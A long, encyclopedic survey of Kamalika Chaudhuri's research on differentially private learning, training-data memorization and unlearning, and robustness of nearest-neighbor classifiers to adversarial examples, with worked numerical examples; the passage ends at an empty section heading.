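# Kamalika Chaudhuri's research on privacy, memorization and adversarial robustness, from classifiers to language-model agents

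## Her career and her work on differentially private learning

Kamalika Chaudhuri is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning systems leak information about the people in their training data, and how hostile input makes these systems fail. Her early papers introduced some of the first practical methods for training classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Her later papers measure what large models memorize from their training data, and what information language models disclose and which instructions they follow when they act on a user's behalf.

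### Career

According to her UC San Diego faculty profile, Kamalika Chaudhuri earned her first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur in 2002 and her doctorate at Berkeley in 2007. After three years as a postdoctoral researcher at UC San Diego, she joined its computer science faculty in July 2010. She has also worked at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and UC San Diego now lists her as an adjunct professor. She was a program chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019 and became president of the ICML Foundation's board in July 2025.

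On her UC San Diego page, Chaudhuri describes her field as "AI privacy, security, safety, and alignment". The page lists former students and postdocs including Casey Meehan and Ruihan Wu, who went to OpenAI; Chicheng Zhang, now on the faculty of the University of Arizona; and Amrita Roy Chowdhury, who went to the University of Michigan. Outside privacy, Chaudhuri helped devise NormalHedge (2009), a method for combining the advice of many predictors without having to tune a learning rate. She has also worked for years on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people should label.

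Her later work uses four terms. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or an email account. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model acts against its user's wishes.

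### Differential privacy

Deleting names from a dataset does little to hide the people in it. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that a few movie ratings with rough dates were enough to pick a person out of Netflix's anonymized records, and other researchers found similar leaks in summary statistics from genetic data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, attaches the guarantee to the algorithm that processes the data. Take a randomized algorithm A and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

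P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S).

The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. Changing one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. An attacker who knows every other record and sees the output can shift the odds between two guesses about the remaining record by at most the same factor. Some papers define D′ as D without the record. Chaudhuri's early papers instead replace the record with another person's, which amounts to one removal and one addition, so the ε of the two versions can differ by a factor of two.

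### Private empirical risk minimization

Many standard classifiers come from one recipe, regularized empirical risk minimization. Each training example is a vector x of features (age, education and so on) with a label y of +1 or −1. A linear classifier is a vector f of weights, and its prediction is the sign of f·x. Training picks the f that minimizes

J(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y f·x) + Λ N(f),

where the sum runs over the n examples. The loss ℓ is large when the prediction is badly wrong. The regularizer N, usually ½‖f‖², penalizes long weight vectors so that f does not fit accidents of the sample, and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression and support vector machines both have this form.

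The minimizer is not private at any ε. It is a fixed function of the data, so if changing one record moves it at all, an output that was certain under D becomes impossible under D′. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, gave two remedies, adding noise to the finished classifier or adding it to the objective before minimizing. The paper appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2011. It extends a 2008 paper by Chaudhuri and Monteleoni and corrects an error in that paper's argument. A survey, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), dates the field of private machine learning from the 2008 paper. Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also had a more general method in 2008, but it was too slow to be practical.

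How much noise is enough depends on how far one record can move the minimizer. Suppose that every x has length at most 1, that the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, and that N is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as ½‖f‖² in every direction. Now swap one record:

- Two loss terms change, each divided by n. The gradient of each has length at most 1/n, so the gradient of J changes by at most 2/n at any point.
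- At the old minimizer the old gradient was zero. The new gradient there is therefore at most 2/n long.
- The new objective curves upward at a rate of at least Λ, so its gradient at any point is at least Λ times the distance from that point to the new minimizer.

So Λ times the distance between the two minimizers is at most 2/n, which means the distance is at most 2/(nΛ). This bound is the *sensitivity* of the training procedure.

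Output perturbation computes the ordinary minimizer and adds a random vector b whose probability density is proportional to e^(−nΛε‖b‖/2). The noise vectors that make D and D′ yield the same published classifier differ by at most 2/(nΛ), so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. The direction of b is uniform, and its length follows a gamma distribution with mean 2d/(nΛε), where d is the number of features.

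With n = 10,000, Λ = 0.01, ε = 1 and 10 features, the sensitivity is 2/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.02 and the average noise length is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. With 100 features, the sensitivity is still 0.02, but the average noise length rises to 2. Logistic regression at this Λ cannot return a weight vector longer than about 12, because a longer one would have a worse objective value than the all-zero vector. The error in a single prediction grows more slowly than the noise length because most of a random vector is perpendicular to any given example. For an example of length 1, the typical error in f·x rises from about 0.07 with 10 features to about 0.2 with 100. Reducing ε to 0.1 multiplies all these noise figures by ten, and using ten times as much data reverses the increase.

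Objective perturbation adds a random linear term, b·f/n, to J and then minimizes. The noise b now has a density proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), with ε′ slightly smaller than ε, so its scale barely depends on n or Λ. The privacy proof uses the fact that, for a given dataset and published f, only one b could have produced f, the one that makes the gradient of the perturbed objective zero there. Swapping a record changes that b by at most 2, which changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε′. The swap also slightly stretches the map from noise to classifiers, by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nΛ))², where c bounds the second derivative of the loss. ε′ is set below ε to allow for this second factor. In the example above, with c = ¼ for logistic regression, the gap between ε and ε′ is only 0.005. If c/(nΛ) is too large for ε to cover the second factor, the algorithm adds extra regularization.

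Objective perturbation has an advantage because the noise is already present during the minimization. The weights therefore move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, whereas noise added to the finished classifier is equally strong in all directions. The advantage appears in Chaudhuri and colleagues' bounds on the number of examples needed to come within α of the loss of a reference classifier f₀. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the dominant term involving d grows as d‖f₀‖²/(α^1.5 ε) for output perturbation in hard problems, and as d‖f₀‖/(αε) for objective perturbation. A problem is hard in this sense when the two classes lie close together, because a narrow gap requires an f₀ with a large norm.

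Both methods require a strongly convex regularizer and a convex, differentiable loss with bounded slope. Objective perturbation, the better method, also requires both functions to be twice differentiable and the loss to have a bounded second derivative. Logistic loss meets all these conditions. The hinge loss used in support vector machines has a kink, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version, the Huber loss. Neither proof covers the L1 penalty, a popular regularizer that sets many weights to exactly zero. They suspect that L1 regularization is inherently hard to make private, because on some datasets one record changes the solution a great deal.

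They tried both methods on two public datasets. Adult has 45,220 usable census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. KDDCup99 holds network connections, of which they used 70,000, and the task is to spot denial-of-service attacks. At ε = 0.1, with the best Λ for each method, the error rates were:

| Dataset and classifier | No privacy | Noise in objective | Noise in output |
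|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| Adult, support vector machine | 15.2% | 20.5% | 23.8% |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16% | 1.13% | 3.04% |
| KDDCup99, support vector machine | 0.13% | 0.64% | 0.92% |

Objective perturbation beats output perturbation in every row. On Adult, a rule that always answers "below $50,000" is wrong about 25% of the time. Private logistic regression kept roughly a third of ordinary training's improvement over that rule with objective perturbation, and less than a tenth with output perturbation. On KDDCup99, where the trivial rule is wrong on about 19% of connections, both private methods are clearly useful, though objective perturbation still makes about seven times as many mistakes as ordinary logistic regression.

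The noise formula explains much of this. Without privacy, the best Λ for logistic regression on Adult was 10⁻⁷. With 105 features and ε = 0.1, output noise at that setting would have an average length of about half a million. Output perturbation did best at Λ = 10⁻², where the average length is about 5. But the penalty at that Λ is strong enough to spoil the classifier even without noise, and ordinary logistic regression has an error rate of 23.2% there.

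The table makes the private methods look slightly better than they are, because choosing the best Λ by looking at the errors also uses the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues gave a private way to choose. It splits the data into one part for each candidate Λ plus a part for testing, trains each candidate on its own part, counts the mistakes z on the test part, and picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(−εz/2). Because each candidate is trained on only a fraction of the data, Adult was too small for this procedure. They ran it in full only on KDDCup99, where objective perturbation again came out ahead and errors usually fell as the training set grew.

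### A limit for continuous data

These results guarantee accuracy relative to a classifier f₀ of bounded length. A stronger result would be a private learner that, given enough examples, does well whatever the distribution of the data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues had shown that this is possible when there are finitely many candidate classifiers or when the data take discrete values. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning* (Chaudhuri and Hsu, 2011) proved that it is impossible in general for continuous data. Even for very simple classes of classifiers, any differentially private algorithm that uses a finite number of examples must fail on some distribution.

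A counting argument shows why, even for a class as simple as thresholds on a line. Each example is a number, and its correct label is +1 above some unknown threshold and −1 below it. For each of K tiny, disjoint intervals on the line, there is a population whose data all lie inside the interval, half on each side of a threshold at its center. A threshold outside the right interval gives every example the same label and is wrong half the time, so a good learner must return a threshold inside the interval with probability at least, say, ½. Any two datasets of n records differ in at most n places, so applying the privacy inequality n times shows that, on any single dataset, the learner must return a threshold in each of the K intervals with probability at least ½e^(−εn). Because the intervals are disjoint, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so n must be at least ln(K/2)/ε. On a continuous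 line K can be arbitrarily large, so no finite n is enough. Without privacy, the number of examples needed does not depend on K.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, so it does not contradict the positive results for empirical risk minimization. The bounds in those results grow with the length of f₀, and separating points that lie arbitrarily close together takes an arbitrarily long f₀. The theorem also has limited practical effect in one dimension. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits can distinguish at most 2⁶⁴ values, and at ε = 0.1 the counting argument then requires about 440 records.

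Researchers later studied whether a looser definition, approximate differential privacy, would remove the obstacle. It lets the inequality fail by a small extra probability δ. Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially private release and learning of threshold functions*, showed that privately releasing approximate answers to all threshold queries over an infinite domain remains impossible under this definition. For learning a threshold, *Privately Learning Thresholds* (2020) cites a 2019 lower bound by Noga Alon and colleagues that still grows with the size of the domain, but extremely slowly. It grows with the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from the domain size, to reach 1 or less, which is five for a domain of 2⁶⁴ values. The obstacle therefore remains, but it hardly matters for any real dataset.

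Chaudhuri and Hsu offered two ways around their own result. The first is to use outside knowledge. If the analyst can choose a reference distribution for the features without looking at the sensitive data, a finite number of examples is enough, and that number depends partly on how close the reference is to the true distribution. The second is to protect only the labels, which is called *label privacy*. For example, an insurer may already know everyone's age and address, so only the diagnosis needs hiding. For this setting they proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed; earlier work had given an upper bound.

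Label privacy has since become a subject of its own, and how many extra examples it requires depends on whether people can trust someone with their labels. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) finds that when a trusted party holds the true labels, privacy adds a separate term to the error, which shrinks as the data grow. If each person must scramble the label before handing it over (the *local* model), the number of examples needed rises by a factor of about 1/ε² when ε is small. *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that in the local model with K possible labels, the error after n examples falls no faster than √(K e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²)/√n, up to a constant. At ε = 0.1, that means on the order of 100 × K times as many examples as learning without privacy.

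### Other methods and other kinds of data

Both methods for empirical risk minimization need an exact and unique minimum, which training a neural network does not provide. In 2013 Shuang Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate instead added noise to every step of stochastic gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. Privacy then depends only on how much one example can change a step, not on the shape of the objective. Their guarantee assumed that gradients had bounded length and that each example appeared in only one batch. Martín Abadi and colleagues published today's standard method, DP-SGD, in 2016. It also adds noise to every step but drops both assumptions. It limits each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length before adding noise, and it tracks the total privacy loss as training reuses examples.

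Analysts rarely compute only a classifier from private data, and several of her papers deal with other computations. Sarwate and Chaudhuri surveyed the field for signal processing researchers in 2013. They had already worked with Kaushik Sinha on privately finding principal components, the directions in which data vary most. Their method draws the directions at random, favoring those that capture more of the variation. Chaudhuri and Staal Vinterbo (2013) reduced the waste in private tuning by letting candidates share the same data instead of each getting a slice. This works when validation scores are stable, meaning that one record barely changes them. For Bayesian statistics, Joseph Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017) made use of the noise already present in a random draw from a posterior distribution, and worked out how to adjust the distribution when there is too little noise.

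Differential privacy can protect too little when records are correlated. In a minute-by-minute log of a person's physical activity, protecting a single minute hides little, because someone who was running at 10:01 was probably running at 10:02 as well. Treating the whole day as one record protects privacy but requires noise on the scale of 1,440 minutes. Pufferfish, a framework by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, lets the analyst specify which facts are secret and which kinds of correlation are plausible, then requires that the output barely change the odds between one secret and another. Song, Yizhen Wang and Chaudhuri (2017) developed a mechanism that works for any Pufferfish specification but can be very slow to compute. They also developed a faster one for data whose dependencies form a known network. It finds a set of records that nearly isolates a given record from distant ones.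 The noise then scales with the number of records on the near side, divided by ε minus the remaining influence. If 21 minutes lie on the near side and the remaining influence is 0.2, then at ε = 1 the scale is about 26 instead of 1,440. The privacy guarantee no longer holds if the analyst's list of plausible correlations omits the true one.

Other papers change the unit of protection or the assumed attacker. In a social network each person knows only their own friendships, so nobody in the local model can see a whole triangle of friends. Jacob Imola, Takao Murakami and Chaudhuri (2021) showed that a second round of questions makes private triangle counts much more accurate. Capacity-bounded differential privacy (2019) protects only against attackers who are limited to a given class of functions, which allows a smaller ε. Meehan, Khalil Mrini and Chaudhuri (2022) developed a method for privately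 producing document embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize documents for use by other programs. The method keeps the embedding's distribution nearly the same when any one sentence is replaced. It chooses at random among candidate embeddings, favoring those deep in the middle of the document's own sentence embeddings, where no single sentence has much influence. This hides a stray remark about an illness but does much less if the writer mentions the illness in every paragraph, the same problem that arises with correlated records.

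ViP (2024), by Yaodong Yu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, scaled private training up to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The model learns by filling in hidden patches of images, which requires no labels, and DP-SGD limits how much it can learn from any one image. At that scale developers usually accept a much larger ε than the 0.1 of the early experiments, and the inequality alone then guarantees little, because at ε = 8 the factor e^ε is almost 3,000. The safety of such a model in practice depends on what an attacker can extract from it. Chuan Guo, Chaudhuri and colleagues had begun to address that question in 2022 with bounds on the reconstruction of training data.

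## What trained models remember about their data

A model, such as one a hospital trains on its patients' records, can reveal its training data in four ways, and each needs its own test.

- The model may copy, producing a training record or something almost identical to it.
- It may remember a fact. Someone who knows part of a patient's record can then use the model to work out another part, more accurately than general medical patterns would allow.
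- It may reveal membership. Someone who already holds a record can tell that it was in the training data, which amounts to a diagnosis if the hospital treats only one disease.
- It may reveal a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with depression. This exposes no single patient, but the hospital may still want to keep it confidential.

Differential privacy limits copying, remembered facts and membership leaks, because each depends on one person's record. It does little to hide properties of the whole dataset, because it is designed to let people learn such statistics safely.

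### Copying

An image generator that copied its training set would pass most of the tests in use around 2020, because those tests compared only the overall spread of generated and real images. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed a test that also uses real images held out of training. The test measures the distance from each generated and each held-out image to the nearest training image. It then counts how often the generated image is closer, across all pairs of one generated and one held-out image.

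Suppose five held-out images lie at distances 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. One generator produces four images at distances 3, 5, 7 and 9. The generated image is closer in 10 of the 20 pairs, or 50%. Another generator produces images at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 5, and is closer in 18 pairs, or 90%. A perfect generator would draw from the same population as the held-out images, so either member of a pair would be equally likely to be closer. At 90%, the generator stays nearer to its training images than fresh real images do. (The paper reports the opposite share, Δ, the chance that the generated image is farther away, so 90% closer is Δ = 0.1.)

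With so few images, 90% could be luck, so the test converts the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations from what a perfect generator would be expected to give. Negative values indicate copying. In the example, 90% gives a z-score of only about −2. With 100 images of each kind, the same 90% gives about −9.8.

A generator may also copy training images in one region of the data and produce poor images in another. If half its images are near-duplicates and half are smudges far from any real image, the overall count is near 50%. Meehan and colleagues therefore group similar training images into regions, score each region separately and average the scores, giving more weight to regions that hold more of the real data. For one generator of handwritten digits, one region scored −8.5 and another +3.3. Poor images in some regions can still offset copying in others when the scores are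 averaged, so the individual scores matter as much as the average.

In their experiments, larger digit generators copied more. BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, also scored below zero, which indicates copying, at nearly all settings on the three kinds of image they tried. The BigGAN evidence is weaker because they had only 50 held-out images per kind, enough for three regions. One region they show as copied scored −1.46, and a score that low would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The test also needs a distance that matches visual similarity. Raw pixel differences do not, so they measured distances between compressed representations of the images.

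Even when the data is divided into regions, copies and poor samples can cancel each other out if they fall in the same region. In *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023), Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri examined the neighborhood of each training example separately. On artificial data that mixed copies with poor samples, their method detected every level of copying they tried. The 2020 test missed the lower levels, even in the region where it found the strongest signs of copying.

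### Remembering facts about one example

Many image models generate nothing and only turn a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. Self-supervised models learn to do this without labels, often by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. A crop of water and a crop of the swan swimming in it therefore move closer together during training. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested whether such a model learns only that water birds live on water, or also remembers which bird was on this particular patch of water. The test has five steps:

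1. Split ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into sets A, B and X. Train one model on A and another on B in the same way.
2. Take a photograph from A and cut out a piece of background that contains none of the labeled object.
3. Give the piece to model A and find the pictures in X with the most similar embeddings. Their most common label is the guess at the missing object.
4. Repeat with model B, which never saw the photograph.
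5. Compare the guesses. If both are right, ordinary correlation can explain it, as when a basketball player in the background suggests a basketball. If only model A is right, it has probably memorized the photograph.

Model A's embedding of a patch of water from one training photograph led to the bird in that photograph, a black swan. When the patch came from a photograph outside the training set, the embedding suggested only some kind of water bird. Meehan and colleagues call this recall of details from training images *déjà vu memorization*.

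With VICReg, a common self-supervised method, guesses from model A were nearly 95% accurate on the 1% of photographs where its neighbors in X agreed most, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Over the whole set, after 1,000 passes through the data, model A was right and model B wrong on more than 15% of photographs. The reverse was true for fewer than 5%, which must be chance because B never saw them. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to estimate that VICReg memorized at least 10% of its training set. The subtraction is needed because the models differ in all their training data, rather than in one photograph, and could disagree for reasons unrelated to memorization.

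The training method made a large difference. On the 20% most confident guesses, the accuracy gap between the two models was just over 30 percentage points for VICReg and Barlow Twins. It was 10 points or less for two other self-supervised methods, SimCLR and BYOL, and about 9 for a classifier trained with labels. Longer training also made memorization worse. VICReg's gap tripled between 250 and 1,000 passes through the training data, but the result of a standard overfitting check barely changed, so a developer relying on that check would have missed the problem.

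The models memorized more than the labels. ImageNet has a single label for badgers, yet backgrounds from badger photographs retrieved badgers of the same species, European or American. The method is limited as a privacy attack because the attacker needs the exact background of a training photograph. The results are stronger evidence that the model contains the information than that an outsider could easily extract it.

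*Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) extended the test to CLIP, a type of model that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. In this version, the caption replaces the background. The test uses a training caption to retrieve pictures from a public collection, then counts how many objects from the original photograph appear in them, including objects that the caption omits. A second model, trained on other data, again accounts for ordinary correlation.

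The main measure is the share of training pairs on which the trained model identifies objects more precisely than the reference model, minus the share on which it does worse. It would be zero without memorization, and it was 9.1% for a model trained on 10 million pairs. Memorization fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, but a small group of pairs remained strongly memorized, so some people's pictures can be badly exposed even when the average is low.

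Hiding a random 30% of each caption's words during training cut the measure from 9.1% to 3.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet without further training fell from 25.2% to 24.1%, but the model improved on tests of how objects relate to each other. *Captured by Captions* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, argues that counting objects misses other things a model may remember, such as their spatial arrangement. It also reports no trade-off between reducing memorization and maintaining performance. The mixed results of hiding words suggest that any trade-off depends partly on which skill is tested.

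Both versions of the test require training a second large model, which is impractical for models that someone else has already trained on all the available data. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced the second model with methods that need less computation. For photographs, they trained a small classifier to guess the object directly from the background, using pictures outside the set under test. For captions, they used an existing text model to find similar captions in a public collection and looked up which objects appeared in the pictures with those captions.

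On photographs, the lower-compute test and the original gave similar overall scores for VICReg and Barlow Twins but agreed much less on individual pictures. Different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on whether correlation could explain a guess. The lower-compute test is therefore useful for comparing models, but it gives weak evidence that a model memorized a given photograph. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that publicly released models memorized less than the same kinds of model trained on 300,000 pictures, and suggest that larger training sets explain the difference. The 2023 experiments had found almost no effect of training-set size between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures, so the benefit may appear only at larger scales or depend on other details of training.

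### Limits on reconstruction

These tests detect only the leaks that a particular method can find, and a better attack might find more. A mathematical bound covers every attack that meets its assumptions. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, asked how accurately an attacker could reconstruct a training record from a differentially private model, even if the attacker knew all the other records.

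Their argument rests on an inequality that Hammersley and, separately, Chapman and Robbins published around 1950. Suppose the unknown value is someone's age, between 0 and 100, and the attacker's estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true age is. Whatever that age is, some other possible age lies at least 50 years away. If the true age changed to that one, the attacker's average estimate would have to move by at least 50 years. But differential privacy ensures that the change barely alters the probabilities of the different models that training could produce. An estimate can move so far on average, in response to such a small change, only if it varies widely from one training run to the next. The inequality makes this exact:

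variance of the estimate ≥ 50² / (e^ε − 1).

At ε = 2, the right-hand side is about 391, so the standard deviation is at least 19.8 years. At the same ε, an attacker may be able to guess correctly up to 88% of the time whether a record was in the training data. Both can hold because membership is a yes-or-no fact, while an age has many possible values, so a model can leak enough to reveal membership without revealing age precisely. This matters in practice because, as Guo and colleagues note, private neural networks needed an ε of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy even on handwritten digits. The protection weakens as ε grows, and at ε = 8 the lower bound on the standard deviation is less than one year.

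The assumption that the attacker is unbiased is a serious restriction. Someone who knows that most people in a dataset are about 40 can guess 40 every time and often come within 20 years without looking at the model. The full theorem covers biased estimates, but its bound for them depends on how much the estimate changes when the data changes. The experiments tested only the unbiased version.

The paper's second bound uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the trained model is to small changes in a record. It is often much tighter than the first and gives each record its own figure. To test it, the researchers trained a classifier of handwritten digits with almost no noise and ran a known reconstruction attack. The attack recovered the images that were most exposed according to the bound and failed on the least exposed. It reconstructed some images more accurately than the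 bound allows, probably because the attack was biased. In a separate experiment on color photographs, the most exposed images were unusual ones that even people found hard to classify.

*Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same inequality to different private data, the input that a user gives to a trained model. For example, a phone might process a photograph partway, add noise to the resulting features and send only those to a server. The method searches for a change that alters the photograph as much as possible and the features as little as possible. If the change shifts one pixel by δ and the features by a distance r, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then any unbiased estimate of that pixel has a variance of at least δ²/(e^(r²/σ²) − 1). Every change gives a valid bound, so the search need not find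 the best one.

| Images and network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | What the bound guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 97.9% | 95.1% | Noticeable error, but rounding pixels to black or white removes most of it |
| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), small network | 70% | 50% | Almost enough to rule out a decent reconstruction |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57% | 54% | Practically nothing |
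| ImageNet, Swin-T | 64% | 54% | Practically nothing |

On CIFAR-10, the setting that came closest to a useful guarantee lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. On ImageNet, the bounds could not rule out reconstructions that look identical to the original, though an attacker may not be able to produce them. The paper suggests combining noise with the cruder measure of sending fewer features. All the tested networks had at least as many features as the image had pixel values, so without noise the features could in principle determine the whole picture.

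### What a membership test proves

Membership inference remains a common way to measure leakage. The usual attack looks for records on which the model has unusually low error, since training reduces error on the training data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that low error only suggests membership, that such attacks sometimes fail on large models, and that some self-supervised methods do not train by minimizing an error of this kind.

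Zhifeng Kong, Amrita Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri raised a different objection in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023). Suppose an attack indicates that a company trained on someone's record. The company can respond with a forged training log that omits the record and still leads to nearly the same model. To forge the log, it replaces each batch that contained the record with one that would have changed the model almost identically. They built such logs for standard image classifiers and concluded that a membership test is weak evidence in a dispute.

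The word "nearly" is open to challenge. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, gave conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same training step. Steps that earlier work had counted as forgeable met these conditions, and small errors in a forged step grew into visible differences by the end of training. An auditor who can rerun the training precisely may therefore expose a false log. Without that access, the objection still holds, but it only limits what an accuser can prove. An attacker who just wants to know whether a patient was in a dataset doesn't need proof.

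### Language models

Research on language models often measures memorization by whether a model can continue a training text word for word. Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, tested whether this measure predicts leaks in conversation. They trained models on invented biographies containing personal details, then trained them to follow instructions and tried to extract the details through chat. Better word-for-word recall did not necessarily mean more leakage. Models that were better at using the information they had learned leaked more, even when they were smaller, and some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others. A filter that blocks exact repetition of training text would therefore miss personal facts that a model rephrases, but removing the facts before training avoids this problem.

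Removing names and other personal details from a dataset does not hide properties of the dataset as a whole. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to recover facts such as the proportion of patients with a given kind of illness. One attack prompts the model to produce many such conversations and counts how often the property appears. The other uses models trained on datasets with known proportions to estimate how the proportion affects the frequency of certain words in their output, then applies that relationship to the target model. The attacks succeeded on several language models. Deleting a few patients' records would hardly change the proportion. Hiding it would require changing the mix of records, which could make the model perform worse.

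### Deleting what a model has learned

Even a few training examples can have a lasting effect on a model. Yao-Yuan Yang, Chi-Ning Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small meaningless pattern to a few training images of one class, and a neural network learned to associate the pattern with the class. They then tried two standard shortcuts for deleting those images' influence: training the network further without them, and estimating their effect and subtracting it. Neither removed the association. Retraining from scratch without the images would remove it, but this takes a huge amount of computation for a large model.

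*Unlearning* methods aim to remove information from a language model without retraining it from scratch. Removing one fact may not be enough if others imply it. If a model has learned that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, removing the fact that Ann is Carl's grandmother achieves little, because the model or its user can still deduce it. At least one of the other two facts must be removed as well. Wu, Yadav and colleagues tested for this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using invented families and rules that connect their relationships. They tried four unlearning methods on four models. Even when the target was a single fact, the methods either left enough information to deduce it or erased many unrelated facts.

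Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different test in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They collected related facts that a model still held, along with its confidence in each, and had other language models judge whether the supposedly forgotten fact could be inferred from them. Common evaluations, which query only the deleted fact, overestimated how much the model had forgotten. If a company responds to a deletion request by checking only that its model no longer answers a direct question about the information, it has not shown that the information is gone.

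How a model first learned a fact also affects how well it can forget it. In *Learning-time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Ruihan Wu, Konstantin Garov and Chaudhuri found that unlearning worked better when the training data had stated a fact in several different wordings. Removing one fact from a passage that contained several was hard. Developers who expect deletion requests could therefore prepare by including several wordings of sensitive records and putting separate facts in separate passages. The varied wording may also make leaks more likely, because it can help a model use a fact flexibly, and in the experiments with invented biographies the models that used their knowledge better leaked more in chat.

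## Robustness to hostile input, from image classifiers to prompt injection

Someone can also make a model fail by tampering with its input. A few marks on a stop sign, too slight for a driver to notice, might cause a car's camera system to classify it as a yield sign. Chaudhuri has studied such attacks since at least 2017, first on simple classifiers and image networks and later on language models.

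A classifier is *robust at radius r* on an example if its prediction stays correct for every input within distance r of that example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, call the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different prediction its *robustness radius*. No useful classifier has a large robustness radius everywhere, because any input near the boundary between two predictions has a small one. The important measure is therefore *robust accuracy*, the share of realistic examples on which the classifier is robust. Researchers usually estimate it by attacking the classifier, which gives an upper limit because a better attack might find more failures.

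Wang and colleagues proposed that poor robustness could come from the data itself, from too few training examples, or from the training algorithm. The later debate about image classifiers is largely about which of these is responsible.

### Nearest neighbors

A k-nearest-neighbor classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the k closest training examples. Wang and colleagues proved that if k stays fixed while the training set grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever similar inputs can have either label.

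Suppose that 90% of the examples in some region are positive and that k is 3. The chance that an input's three nearest neighbors are all negative is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But with enough data, even a tiny area around an input contains thousands of separate spots, each with its own three nearest examples. Among 5,000 such spots, the chance that at least one has three negative neighbors is over 99%, and an attacker only has to move the input to that spot. More data makes the attack easier because the spots lie closer together. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this weakness. With k = 1 and unlimited data, the classifier is right 82% of the time in this region, compared with 90% for the best possible rule, but its robustness radius is zero.

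Letting many more neighbors vote solves this problem. If k, the number of neighbors, grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n examples with d features, the vote around every input comes close to the true proportion of labels. The classifier then becomes as robust as the rule that always picks the more likely label. Ignoring constants, 10 features and 10,000 examples would require about 960 neighbors for each prediction. Wang and colleagues considered such values too high for practical use and left open whether k has to be so large.

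Their alternative keeps k = 1 but removes some training points. It always keeps an example if a large majority of its neighbors share its label and the same label clearly prevails around every other training example within distance r. In the experiments, "clearly" meant more than 95% of the vote. The method then removes as few of the other examples as possible so that no two remaining examples with opposite labels lie within r of each other. This removes a stray negative example from a positive region, so an attacker can no longer exploit it. With enough data, the method guarantees a robustness radius close to r in dense regions where one label dominates.

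They tested it on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and on a task of judging the age of abalones from seven measurements. Against attackers who knew everything about the classifier, it did better at every attack strength than ordinary nearest neighbors and than versions with adversarial examples added to the training set. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly less accurate than the others under weak attacks and more accurate under strong ones. The training set had only 2,000 of these images, each with 784 pixels, so the data were sparse, and the theory guarantees little for sparse data.

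### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

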